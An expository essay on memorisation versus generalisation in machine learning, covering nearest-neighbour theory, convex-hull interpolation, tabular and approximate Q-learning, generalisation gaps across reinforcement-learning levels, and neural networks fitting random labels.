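# Memorisation, generalisation and the view of trained models as lookup tables

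## Memorising, interpolating and generalising

Training adjusts a machine learning model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match a collection of examples. Nobody writes out the rule that turns an input into an output. When the trained model gives a correct answer, it may have stored that answer during training, it may be blending stored answers to similar inputs, or it may have learned a rule that produces the answer, just as someone who can add can work out a sum they have never seen. It is hard to tell which from a correct answer alone.

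Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples that cannot be inferred from the other examples. Generalisation means predicting correctly on inputs outside the training examples. Much of the argument about AI depends on these two terms. Critics of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have called them "stochastic parrots" and a "blurry JPEG of the web". The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* criticises both phrases. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, interprets the dispute as a proxy for a vaguer one about whether such models understand anything.

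### Training error and test error

The training set is the examples a model learns from. The test set is examples from the same source that the model's builders kept back for checking. Training error and test error are the model's average errors on the two sets, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Training lowers the training error, but people want a low test error, as Isola (2024) reminds his students in *NN Generalization*.

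A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and an instrument measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each time half a unit too high or too low with equal chance. Say the readings are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.5. The straight line with the smallest average squared error on these readings is y = x + 0.1. It passes through none of them, and its training error is 0.24. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, so it can pass through all five readings exactly, with a training error of zero.

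We now take new readings at the halfway points 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, with the same kind of noise. The squared errors that follow include 0.25 from noise that no model could predict.

| Model | Training error | Expected test error | Generalisation gap | Prediction at x = 6 (true value 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 6.1 |
| Degree-four polynomial | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 21.5 |

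The polynomial fits chance features of the five readings, which makes it inaccurate elsewhere. Fitting chance features of the training set in a way that raises test error is called overfitting. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, gives the rule of thumb that a model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly". Hsu (2019) quotes this rule in *Predictive models from interpolation* in order to question it.

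*Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistics notebook, works through the general formula behind the example. If fresh readings are taken at the same x positions, the model's squared error on them exceeds its training error, on average, by twice the covariance between the noise in each original reading and the model's prediction at that position. The covariance measures how much of the noise the model has absorbed. A model that fits the original readings exactly has absorbed all of it, so its average squared error on the fresh readings is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The true rule would have an average squared error of σ². In the example, these errors are 0.5 for the model and 0.25 for the true rule.

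But the notebook also notes that every exact fit has the same error, 2σ², at the old positions, whatever it does in between. The formula therefore can't be used to tell good exact fits from bad ones, and some large models do fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

### From a lookup table to the nearest neighbour

A lookup table returns the entry stored under an exactly matching input and returns nothing for any other input. This works for multiplication up to 12 × 12, which takes 144 entries, but a full table for images would be far too large. For images of 28 by 28 pixels in which each pixel is either black or white, it would need 2^784 rows, or about 10^236. MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits at this resolution, has pixels in shades of grey, so its full table would be larger still. Its 60,000 training examples fill only 60,000 rows, and the table has no entry for a new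 7 that differs from a stored 7 by a single pixel. Chatterjee (2018) writes in *Learning and Memorization* that direct memorisation with a lookup table "obviously does not generalize".

Freeborn uses the table to say more exactly what memorising is. Let L(D) be the number of bits it takes to list the data outright. A hypothesis H compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, if the bits for stating the hypothesis, plus the bits for whatever it leaves unexplained, come to less than the plain list. A table fails this test because it *is* the plain list, and it grows by a row with every example. The rule y = x stays the same length however many readings arrive. Freeborn adds that compression alone is not enough, since a classifier that goes by the background of a photograph also compresses its training data, and then fails when the background changes.

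Adding a distance, a measure of how far apart two inputs are, lets the table predict labels for inputs it has not stored. For black-and-white images, the distance can be the number of pixels on which two images differ. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. Its training consists of storing the examples, and its training error is zero as long as no two identical inputs carry different labels, because every stored example is its own nearest neighbour.

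Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, showed that with two classes and an unlimited supply of examples, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the problem. R is above zero whenever the input does not determine the label, as when the same scrawl may be one writer's 4 and another's 9.

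Let p be the probability that the label at an input x is 1 rather than 0. With unlimited examples, the nearest stored neighbour is practically identical to x, so its label is another independent draw with the same probability p. The rule errs when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The best possible classifier picks the likelier label and errs with probability r, the smaller of p and 1 − p. Since p(1 − p) equals r(1 − r), the neighbour rule's error at x is 2r(1 − r). The average of r over all inputs is R, and because the curve r(1 − r) bends downwards, its average is at most R(1 − R). The rule's overall error is therefore at most 2R(1 − R).

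For R = 5% the bound is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. If every input has the same 5% chance of an odd label, half of the 9.5% comes from new inputs with an odd label, and half from new inputs with an ordinary label whose stored neighbour has an odd one. Because the rule stores all the noise, its error rate is 4.5 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier. Cover (1982) summarised the result in *This Week's Citation Classic* by saying that, in an infinite sample, the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information.

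The original proof required some smoothness in how inputs and labels are distributed. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gave proofs that hold for every distribution over inputs with a fixed number of coordinates. No version of the theorem gives the sample size needed. The step that puts the neighbour "practically on top of x" is the weak one in practice, because the nearest of 60,000 images in 784 dimensions may be far from x.

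Even so, the theorem shows that the nearest-neighbour rule can generalise while storing all its training data. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* calls it the original "memorize the training data" approach. The rule holds the same 60,000 rows as the useless table, and differs only in using a distance to find the stored row closest to a new input.

Classical learning theory does not rule out that a model able to memorise its training set can also generalise, although people often thought it did. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that the theory's bounds allow such a model to have an arbitrarily bad test error but do not imply that it will. Neural networks that can fit randomly assigned labels do predict well when the labels are real. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) goes further and treats memorisation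 as the foundation of generalisation, though this is more a research programme than a finding.

### Two meanings of "interpolation"

Much of the theoretical literature uses "interpolation" to mean zero error on the training set, noise included. In ordinary mathematics, interpolation means predicting for an input between known ones by blending their answers, and extrapolation means predicting for an input beyond them. A model can do either whether or not it fits its training examples exactly. The degree-four polynomial above passes through every reading and the straight line passes through none, but both interpolate at x = 1.5 and extrapolate at x = 6. "Exact fit" is the better name for zero training error because it leaves "interpolation" free for prediction between known points.

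The meaning of "between" is clear on a number line, but for images described by 784 numbers it needs a definition, usually one based on the convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For points on a line, it is the segment from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them.

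### Do new inputs lie between the old ones?

A popular explanation of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) is that it works by interpolating and breaks down when it has to extrapolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) objects that, on the hull definition, almost no interpolation occurs. The argument rests on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. For N points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball, the chance that another point drawn the same way falls inside their hull approaches one as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and zero if N is below it. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100 and about 10^115 for d = 784.

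This is because a point inside the hull must not be extreme in any direction, and a high-dimensional space has so many directions that nearly every point is extreme in at least one. Images are not spread evenly through a ball, but *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) derives exponential requirements for other families of distributions too, and real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues represented images from MNIST and two sets of photographs using more and more of their pixels, and the share of test images inside the training hull fell to almost zero well before they reached the full image.

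Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether images lay inside the hull in a trained network's representation, the list of intermediate numbers it computes from an image before picking a label. They used a network that produces 512 such numbers and kept a random selection of them. With 10 numbers, 95% of MNIST test images lay inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for MNIST and 1% or less for the two photograph sets. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already found that every test image of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, lay outside the hull in pixel space. The CIFAR-10 test images were also all outside the hull in a trained network's 64-number representation. In pixel space, even the most distant CIFAR-10 test image was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter away.

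The geometry is not in doubt, but the hull may not be the right test of "between", because whether a point lies inside it depends on the coordinates. Freeborn retells an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on even numbers to return its input unchanged. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. In binary, though, every even number ends in 0, so 7, which ends in 1, lies outside the hull of all of them.

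A second difficulty is that natural data may lie on a curved surface of few dimensions inside the large space, which is known as the manifold hypothesis. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) gives the example of the positions of the world's mobile phones. Each position takes three coordinates, but together they trace out the Earth's two-dimensional surface, and interpolation should follow that curve. If the Earth were a perfect sphere and every phone lay on its surface, each phone would fall outside the convex hull of all the others, even one on a crowded train. Each would therefore count as extrapolation under the definition, but we couldn't infer from this how hard it would be to guess the phone's country.

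Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) used this idea in a reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 numbers in the last layer before the decision. He then trained a second network to compress those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the original network to classify as accurately as before. In those few dimensions, almost all test images lay inside the training hull, and the better networks needed fewer dimensions.

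This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 50,000 or so training points in eight dimensions, nearly anything from the same source will fall inside the hull, whatever the network has learned. Balestriero and colleagues also warned that methods for reducing dimensions make data look more interpolated than it is. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies in the hull of the others, but none of the eight standard methods they tested preserved this property when flattening the cube to two dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot can answer that his eight numbers, unlike the flattened cube, keep everything the classifier needs.

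Bonnasse-Gahot's other result matters more. At 16 dimensions about half the test images fell outside the hull, so he could check whether the networks did better on images inside it. They did, but not reliably. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better guide. The networks usually classified a test image correctly if it was close to a training image, even when it lay outside the hull, and were at risk of misclassifying one that was inside the hull but far from any training image. These were small networks on two easy image sets, and larger systems might behave differently. The two camps nearly agree about the hull itself, however. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that lying inside it is no guide to generalisation, and Bonnasse-Gahot found much the same. Freeborn thinks that both descriptions are probably right, and that most predictions lie outside the hull but near the curved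 surface of the data.

### Four questions for every case

If distance to stored examples matters this much, then it matters a great deal where a model's distance comes from. The nearest-neighbour rule gets its distance from whoever sets it up, while a neural network builds a representation of its own in training. Four questions bring out such differences, and each of the ten cases that follow answers them:

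- What does the model store?
- How does it match a new input to what it has stored?
- What happens on inputs it has never seen?
- What does the evidence rule out?

The nearest-neighbour rule stores every training example and gives an unseen input the label of the closest one, measured by a fixed distance, however far away it is. Cover and Hart's theorem shows that a model can store all the noise in its training data and still predict.

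## Q-learning with a table of values

Q-learning, in its original form, finds table entries only by exact match. Unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, it has no distance measure to relate a new input to its stored rows, so the table is no use in a situation the program has not encountered. Although this resembles pure memorisation, the table holds estimates rather than records of past events, and these can be right about routes the program never took.

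Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent is always in some state, such as a square of a maze, and chooses an action, such as a step to the right. The environment then gives it a numerical reward and moves it to a new state. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and the reward for a good move may come many steps later.

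A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The Q-value of a state and an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted sum an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew every Q-value would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

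Chris Watkins introduced a way of learning these numbers in his doctoral thesis of 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and every entry has a starting value, usually 0. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and it counts as 0 if the journey ends there. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value that the table currently holds for the best next action. The bracket is the target minus the old entry, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets what fraction of that difference the update removes. With α = 0.5, the entry moves halfway to the target.

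The target contains another entry of the same table, which may itself be wrong. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping, and it isn't obvious that it should work. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes it as learning "a guess from a guess".

### A corridor of three cells

An agent moves along a corridor of three cells with a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The agent starts each episode in cell 1 and always moves right. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and all Q-values start at 0. The table below gives the Q-values for moving right.

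| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 passes | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 passes | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 10 passes | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, the steps out of cells 1 and 2 have a target of 0, because they give no reward and lead to cells whose entries are 0. The last step has a target of 1 and moves the entry for cell 3 halfway there, to 0.5. On the second pass, the step from cell 2 therefore has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for cell 2 becomes 0.225. By the third pass, the entry for cell 3 is 0.75, so the same step has a target of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the entry for cell 2 rises from 0.225 to 0.45. Cell 1 also gets its first non-zero value on that pass.

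Each pass therefore carries the reward one cell further back through the table. The agent needs no map of the corridor for its estimates to converge to the true Q-values. The goal is worth 1 from cell 3, and that value is discounted once from cell 2 and twice from cell 1.

### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the values come out right in general. Their theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the chances of each next state and the average reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property: how the agent got to a state makes no difference to what happens next. Rewards must be bounded, and γ must be below 1. Under these conditions, every entry of the table tends to the true Q-value with probability 1, as long as the learning rates used on successive visits to each pair satisfy

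Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞.

The rates must add up to infinity so that the updates can move an entry any distance, however bad its starting value. Their squares must have a finite sum so that the steps shrink fast enough for the noise in the rewards to average out. The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions, and their squares add up to about 0.645. A constant rate of 0.5 breaks the condition on the squares. This does no harm in the corridor, because nothing there is random, but in a noisy environment the entries would keep fluctuating forever.

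Rates below 1 can only add up to infinity if there are infinitely many of them, so the agent must try every action in every state infinitely many times. Watkins and Dayan regard this as the most important condition, and add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. An action tried only a hundred times may have given poor results every time by chance. In practice, an agent usually takes a random action some small fraction of the time, say 10%, and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. This policy is called epsilon-greedy, after the Greek letter for the small fraction. Like Cover and Hart's theorem on nearest neighbours, the result concerns unlimited data and does not give a number of visits after which the table is good enough.

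The proof uses an imaginary card game, which also shows how the table relates to the agent's experience. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate α from one step the agent took. The cards are stacked in order with the newest on top, and a card at the very bottom holds the starting values. To play from state s with action a, the player removes cards from the top until one matches s and a, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written on it and continues with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value, and the game ends.

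Watkins and Dayan showed that the table's entry for s and a equals the value of playing this game as well as possible. As the deck grows, the odds in the game approach those in the real environment, so the entries approach the true Q-values.

We can check this against the corridor, where the coin is fair. After three passes, a player in cell 1 reaches the goal only by tossing heads on a card for cell 1, then on a card for cell 2 from an earlier pass, then on a card for cell 3 from a pass before that. Three passes allow only one such sequence, which has probability 1/8. The reward is worth 0.81 from cell 1, and 0.81/8 is the 0.101 in the table. From cell 2 the player needs at least two heads in three tosses, which has probability 1/2 and gives 0.45. From cell 3 the player needs at least one head, which has probability 7/8 and gives 0.875.

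### States the agent never visits

Each update changes only the entry for the state-action pair the agent has just tried. A pair the agent never tries therefore keeps its starting value, however much it resembles pairs the agent has tried many times.

Suppose the building has a second corridor, identical to the first except for its green walls instead of white ones. If the state includes wall colour, the green corridor has its own three rows in the table. After a million passes down the white corridor, the green rows still hold 0, 0 and 0. If the designer had initially filled the table with fives, those rows would still hold 5, 5 and 5. Unlike an ordinary lookup table, a Q-table always returns a number, but for an untried state-action pair, the designer chose that number and it carries no information about the environment. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and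 the table corresponds to a kernel that scores identical inputs 1 and all others 0.

Sutton and Barto give a less artificial example. In noughts and crosses, two different positions can turn into the same board through two different moves. The two pairs of position and move must have the same value, because the rest of the game is the same. A Q-table still keeps them in separate rows, so the agent has to learn each value from scratch. If the table instead has one row for each board after the move, the two pairs share a row, and anything the agent learns from one applies to the other at once. How far a table can generalise therefore depends on what counts as a state.

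### Why the table is not a record of experience

Memorisation concerns what is peculiar to single examples, and most of what a Q-table holds is not of that kind. The table can still seem to memorise, because it has a row for every situation, matches inputs exactly and is blank where the agent has not been.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with eight undiscounted episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0 and then ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. Six of the eight visits to B earned a reward of 1, so its value should be 3/4. The remaining problem is to estimate the value of A.

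The value of A could be estimated as 0, because the only journey from A earned 0, or as 3/4, because A led to B and B is worth 3/4. A method that averages the recorded totals gives 0, which fits the single example exactly. Temporal-difference learning, the family of bootstrapping methods that includes Q-learning, converges to 3/4 if it goes over the eight journeys repeatedly. That estimate doesn't match the total from the only journey from A, but Sutton and Barto expect it to have the lower error on future journeys if the environment has the Markov property.

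The answer 0 is memorisation in the strict sense, since nobody could have inferred it from the other seven journeys, whereas the answer 3/4 comes mostly from those seven. Both answers would be stored in the same row of the same table, so we cannot tell from the form of storage whether a learner has memorised.

Values that spread backwards can also join parts of two journeys into a route the agent never took. Suppose a west door and an east door open onto the same hall, where a left turn leads to an empty cupboard and a right turn leads to a goal worth 1. On Monday the agent enters by the west door, turns left and earns nothing. On Tuesday it enters by the east door, turns right and earns 1. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the table's entry for turning right is now 0.5, and its entry for the west door is still 0.

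When Monday's steps go through the update rule again, the step from the west door leads to the hall, whose best entry is 0.5, so the step's target is 0.45 and its entry rises to 0.225. If we keep replaying both days, the entry approaches 0.9. An agent that starts at the west door and follows the highest entries will walk into the hall and turn right, although it has never gone from the west door to the goal. Watkins and Dayan's theorem does not require the steps to form continuous journeys. Watkins and Dayan also point out that endless replaying amounts to working out the best actions for the sample of the environment the agent has seen.

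This depends on the hall being the same state on both days. If the goal is behind a locked door and the key hangs by the east entrance, the joined route fails. The table can represent the difference only if the state includes whether the agent has the key.

A Q-table can even describe behaviour that the agent never shows. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time, which makes walking along the edge dangerous. Q-learning still learns the values of the shortest path, right beside the drop, because the maximum in its target assumes the best action at every later step. The agent therefore still falls off occasionally. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the entry for the action that the agent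 actually takes next. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Methods like Q-learning, which learn about one policy while the agent follows another, are called off-policy.

The size of the table is another reason not to read it as a record. The nearest-neighbour rule adds a row for every example, but the corridor needs only three entries for moving right, whether the agent has made one pass or a million. Once those entries have reached 0.81, 0.9 and 1, nobody could tell from them how many passes the agent had made. Sutton and Barto compare temporal-difference learning with estimating the chance of moving from each state to each other state and then calculating values from those estimates. With n states, the second method takes on the order of n² numbers and n³ steps of calculation, while temporal-difference learning can approximate the same answer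 with n numbers.

The deck of cards in Watkins and Dayan's proof records what happened, and the table summarises the deck. Storing answers in a table is different from memorising what happened, and these examples show that we can't infer one from the other.

### From separate entries to shared parameters

Exact matching is impractical when there are many states, as it was with images. An agent that plays a game from the pixels on a screen will hardly ever see the same state twice. Function approximation addresses this by replacing the table with a formula whose parameters are shared between states.

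The simplest formula is a weighted sum. Describe each state by a list of numbers, its features x₁, …, x_d, and let its value be

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + … + w_d x_d(s).

After each step, every weight changes by α × (target − v(s)) × its feature. With one-hot features, each state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all the others. The value of a state is then its own weight, and an update changes only that weight, so the formula is identical to the table. For Q-values, each pair of state and action has its own feature. A table is therefore one end of a range of formulas, and we can move along the range by letting the features overlap.

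State aggregation sorts the states into groups and gives each group one value. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a random walk over 1,000 states in a row. Each walk starts at state 500 and repeatedly jumps at random to one of the 100 states to its left or the 100 to its right, until it leaves the row. The reward is −1 for leaving on the left and +1 for leaving on the right. The walk involves no choices, so the task is only to learn each state's value. The true values rise from left to right in a nearly straight line.

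Sutton and Barto divide the states into 10 groups of 100. After 100,000 journeys, the learned values form a staircase of ten flat steps, close to the best any ten-step staircase could do. A state the journeys never reached would now get its group's value, which is usually a fair guess. But states 1 and 100 must share a value although their true values differ, while state 101, next to state 100, gets a different one. Sharing also makes the values depend on where the agent spends its time. The agent is in state 100 more than three times as often as in state 1, so the leftmost group's value is closer to the true value of state 100.

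With features that take more than two values, an update spreads further. In the corridor example, suppose the value of moving right is w times the cell number, with w starting at 0 and α = 0.1. A single step from cell 3 to the goal has a target of 1, so it adds 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3 to w. The values of the three cells become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, although no update has taken place in cells 1 and 2. The formula also extrapolates without limit. If the corridor were lengthened to five cells, the fifth would get a value of 1.5, which is more than the agent could ever earn.

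Choosing features means choosing what counts as similar, and a poor choice can make the correct values impossible to represent. In pole balancing, for example, fast rotation is bad if the pole is leaning far over but good if it is swinging back upright. A weighted sum of the angle and the speed cannot represent this without a further feature that combines the two, as Sutton and Barto explain.

A neural network learns its features during training, so a designer doesn't have to supply them. In a deep Q-network, the input is a state, such as a few frames of a game, and the output is one Q-value for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between the output and the same target as before, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Google DeepMind reported in 2015 that such a network played 49 Atari games at about the level of a professional games tester. To keep training steady, an older copy of the network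 supplied the targets, and the agent learned from random samples of a store of past steps. That store is a record of experience, much like the deck of cards, but the finished agent plays without it.

### What sharing costs

Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies only to tables, and they note that Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. Sutton and Barto attribute this problem to combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which they call the "deadly triad". Any two of these can be safe together, but Q-learning with a neural network uses all three.

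A two-state example from Sutton and Barto shows the mechanism. The formula has one parameter, w, and gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. The agent can step from the first state to the second. All rewards are 0, so the right answer is w = 0. If w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This is above the state's current value of 1, so the update raises w to 1.08. But this also raises the value of the second state from 2 to 2.16, which raises the next target. Each repetition of the update multiplies w by 1.08, so w reaches about 2,200 after 100 repetitions. In a table, the second entry would stay at 2, so the first would only approach 1.8.

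Normally the step out of the second state prevents w from growing. If that step ends the journey with a reward of 0, its target is 0, and the update multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that takes the two steps in turn multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648 on each journey, so w shrinks towards 0, its correct value. Off-policy training can let w keep growing, because the training data may repeat the first step many times without including the second.

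This can happen even when there are more parameters than states, as in Leemon Baird's counterexample, which has seven states and eight parameters. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. All rewards are 0, and γ = 0.99. The estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states, and that of the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. Setting every parameter to 0 gives exactly the right values, and so do many other settings.

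The agent picks the action that leads to the seventh state one time in seven, while learning the value of a policy that always picks it. Under the usual temporal-difference update, the weights grow without limit for any positive learning rate. The same thing happens if each update averages over every possible next state, so random sampling is not the cause. If the updates instead visit the states as often as the policy being evaluated would, the weights converge.

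It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Similar counterexamples exist for Q-learning itself, but as of 2018 Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which it had diverged while the agent followed an epsilon-greedy policy based on its own values, though nobody had proved that it couldn't. They also report that stability is guaranteed for methods that do not extrapolate from the targets they have seen. These include nearest-neighbour methods, which blend stored answers, but not neural networks, which can go beyond them.

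### Agents on levels they have not seen

A network can give sensible values to new states, but it may not. For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers rarely checked, because they trained and scored an agent on the same game. If the game always starts the same way, an agent can do well by storing one good sequence of moves. In 2018, several groups began training agents on a fixed number of levels and testing them on new levels of the same game.

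*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained agents on a single level of a game based on Zelda. They scored close to the maximum on that level, but on other levels they often did worse than a policy that moved at random. Training on four levels brought high scores on all four but only marginally better scores on new levels.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the generalisation gap changes with the number of training levels. Each level was a random seed, a number that fixes how a simulated task begins. They trained agents on various numbers of seeds and tested each agent on 100 others. The gap here is the average total reward on the training seeds minus the average on the test seeds.

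In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, about 10 seeds were enough for good generalisation. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, 5 were enough. In a harder version of the throwing task, there were five boxes and the agent was told which one counted. The agents overfitted on this version even with 100 seeds. With one seed, the test score rose a little at first and then fell as training continued.

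Another task used the MNIST digits. The agent starts in the middle of a covered image, uncovers a small window with each move and tries to name the digit. Zhang and colleagues still found a gap between training and test performance after training on 10,000 images. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used randomly generated mazes in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. It found a sizeable gap even after training on 20,000 mazes.

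| Task | Training levels | Result on new levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrower, one box | 5 | Good generalisation | Zhang and colleagues |
| Acrobot | About 10 | Good generalisation | Zhang and colleagues |
| Thrower, five boxes | 100 | Gap remains | Zhang and colleagues |
| Covered MNIST digits | 10,000 | Gap remains | Zhang and colleagues |
| Random mazes | 20,000 | Sizeable gap remains | *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* |

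So the number of levels at which an agent moves from storing to generalising depends on how much the levels differ and on how the agent sees them. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart from two kinds of input. The agents did not overfit when given four numbers for the positions and speeds, but they clearly did when given pictures of the same scene. In pictures, two nearly identical situations may differ in many pixels, and the network has to learn that they are alike.

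These figures come from small networks in 2018, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in larger agents now. The test design is still used, usually with Procgen, a set of games whose levels are generated by a program. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays new ones from a practically endless supply. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows this procedure with a modern form of Q-learning, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same split for agents that practise inside a learned simulation of the game. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains on only 20 levels of CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, and tests on 500 new ones.

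The gap alone is also easy to misread. Suppose random play scores 3 points in a game. An agent that scores 10 on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a gap of 4, and so does an agent that scores 7 and 3. The first agent has learned something that carries over to new levels, but the second scores no better on them than random play. What the gap measures is still an open question, and it is the title of a 2026 paper, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*

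A gap shows that an agent has failed to generalise, but it doesn't show what the agent stored instead. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out by altering the rewards. They divided the states of a task into three regions and, with a chosen probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers stayed fixed for each seed but differed between seeds, so an agent could learn them only by storing them. Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards easily, while those trained on 100 seeds mostly ignored them and learned the true reward, until the probability reached 1 and no true reward was left.

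Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network lacking the capacity to store so many random rewards. That may not be the whole reason, because three regions and 100 seeds make only 300 multipliers, which is not many for a neural network. The network's input is the current state, which need not reveal the seed the episode started from, so the network may have been unable to distinguish the seeds whatever its capacity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the pole-balancing version of the test, which is that any policy that keeps the pole up to collect random positive rewards will also do well on the true ones. But the throwing task gave a similar pattern, with random rewards easy to store for one seed and much harder for 100.

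## Neural networks trained on random labels

An agent given random rewards could only store them. Random labels do the same job for image classifiers, where the result was much clearer. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016; not the Zhang and colleagues of the agent experiments) gave every training image a random label, so one frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". Nothing in a picture helps to predict such a label, so a network that gets the training labels right must have stored them.

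### Fitting labels that carry no information

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of their network designs, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters to every part of an image. The others were multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in assumptions about images.

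The table shows percentage accuracy without regularisation. Regularisation is any measure meant to limit overfitting, such as penalising large parameters (weight decay), switching off random units during training (dropout) or training on cropped and recoloured copies of the images (data augmentation).

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
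|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

The networks trained on random labels were close to perfect on their training images but no better than guessing on new ones. Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Training needed no special settings and took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

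Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the images instead of the labels. They applied the same shuffle of the pixels to every image, then a different shuffle to each image, and then replaced the images with noise. The networks fitted all of these too. They began to fit noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of frogs do.

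Another version of the experiment gave each CIFAR-10 label a fixed probability of being replaced with a random one. The networks fit the training data perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the same network memorised the wrong labels and still learned something from the correct ones.

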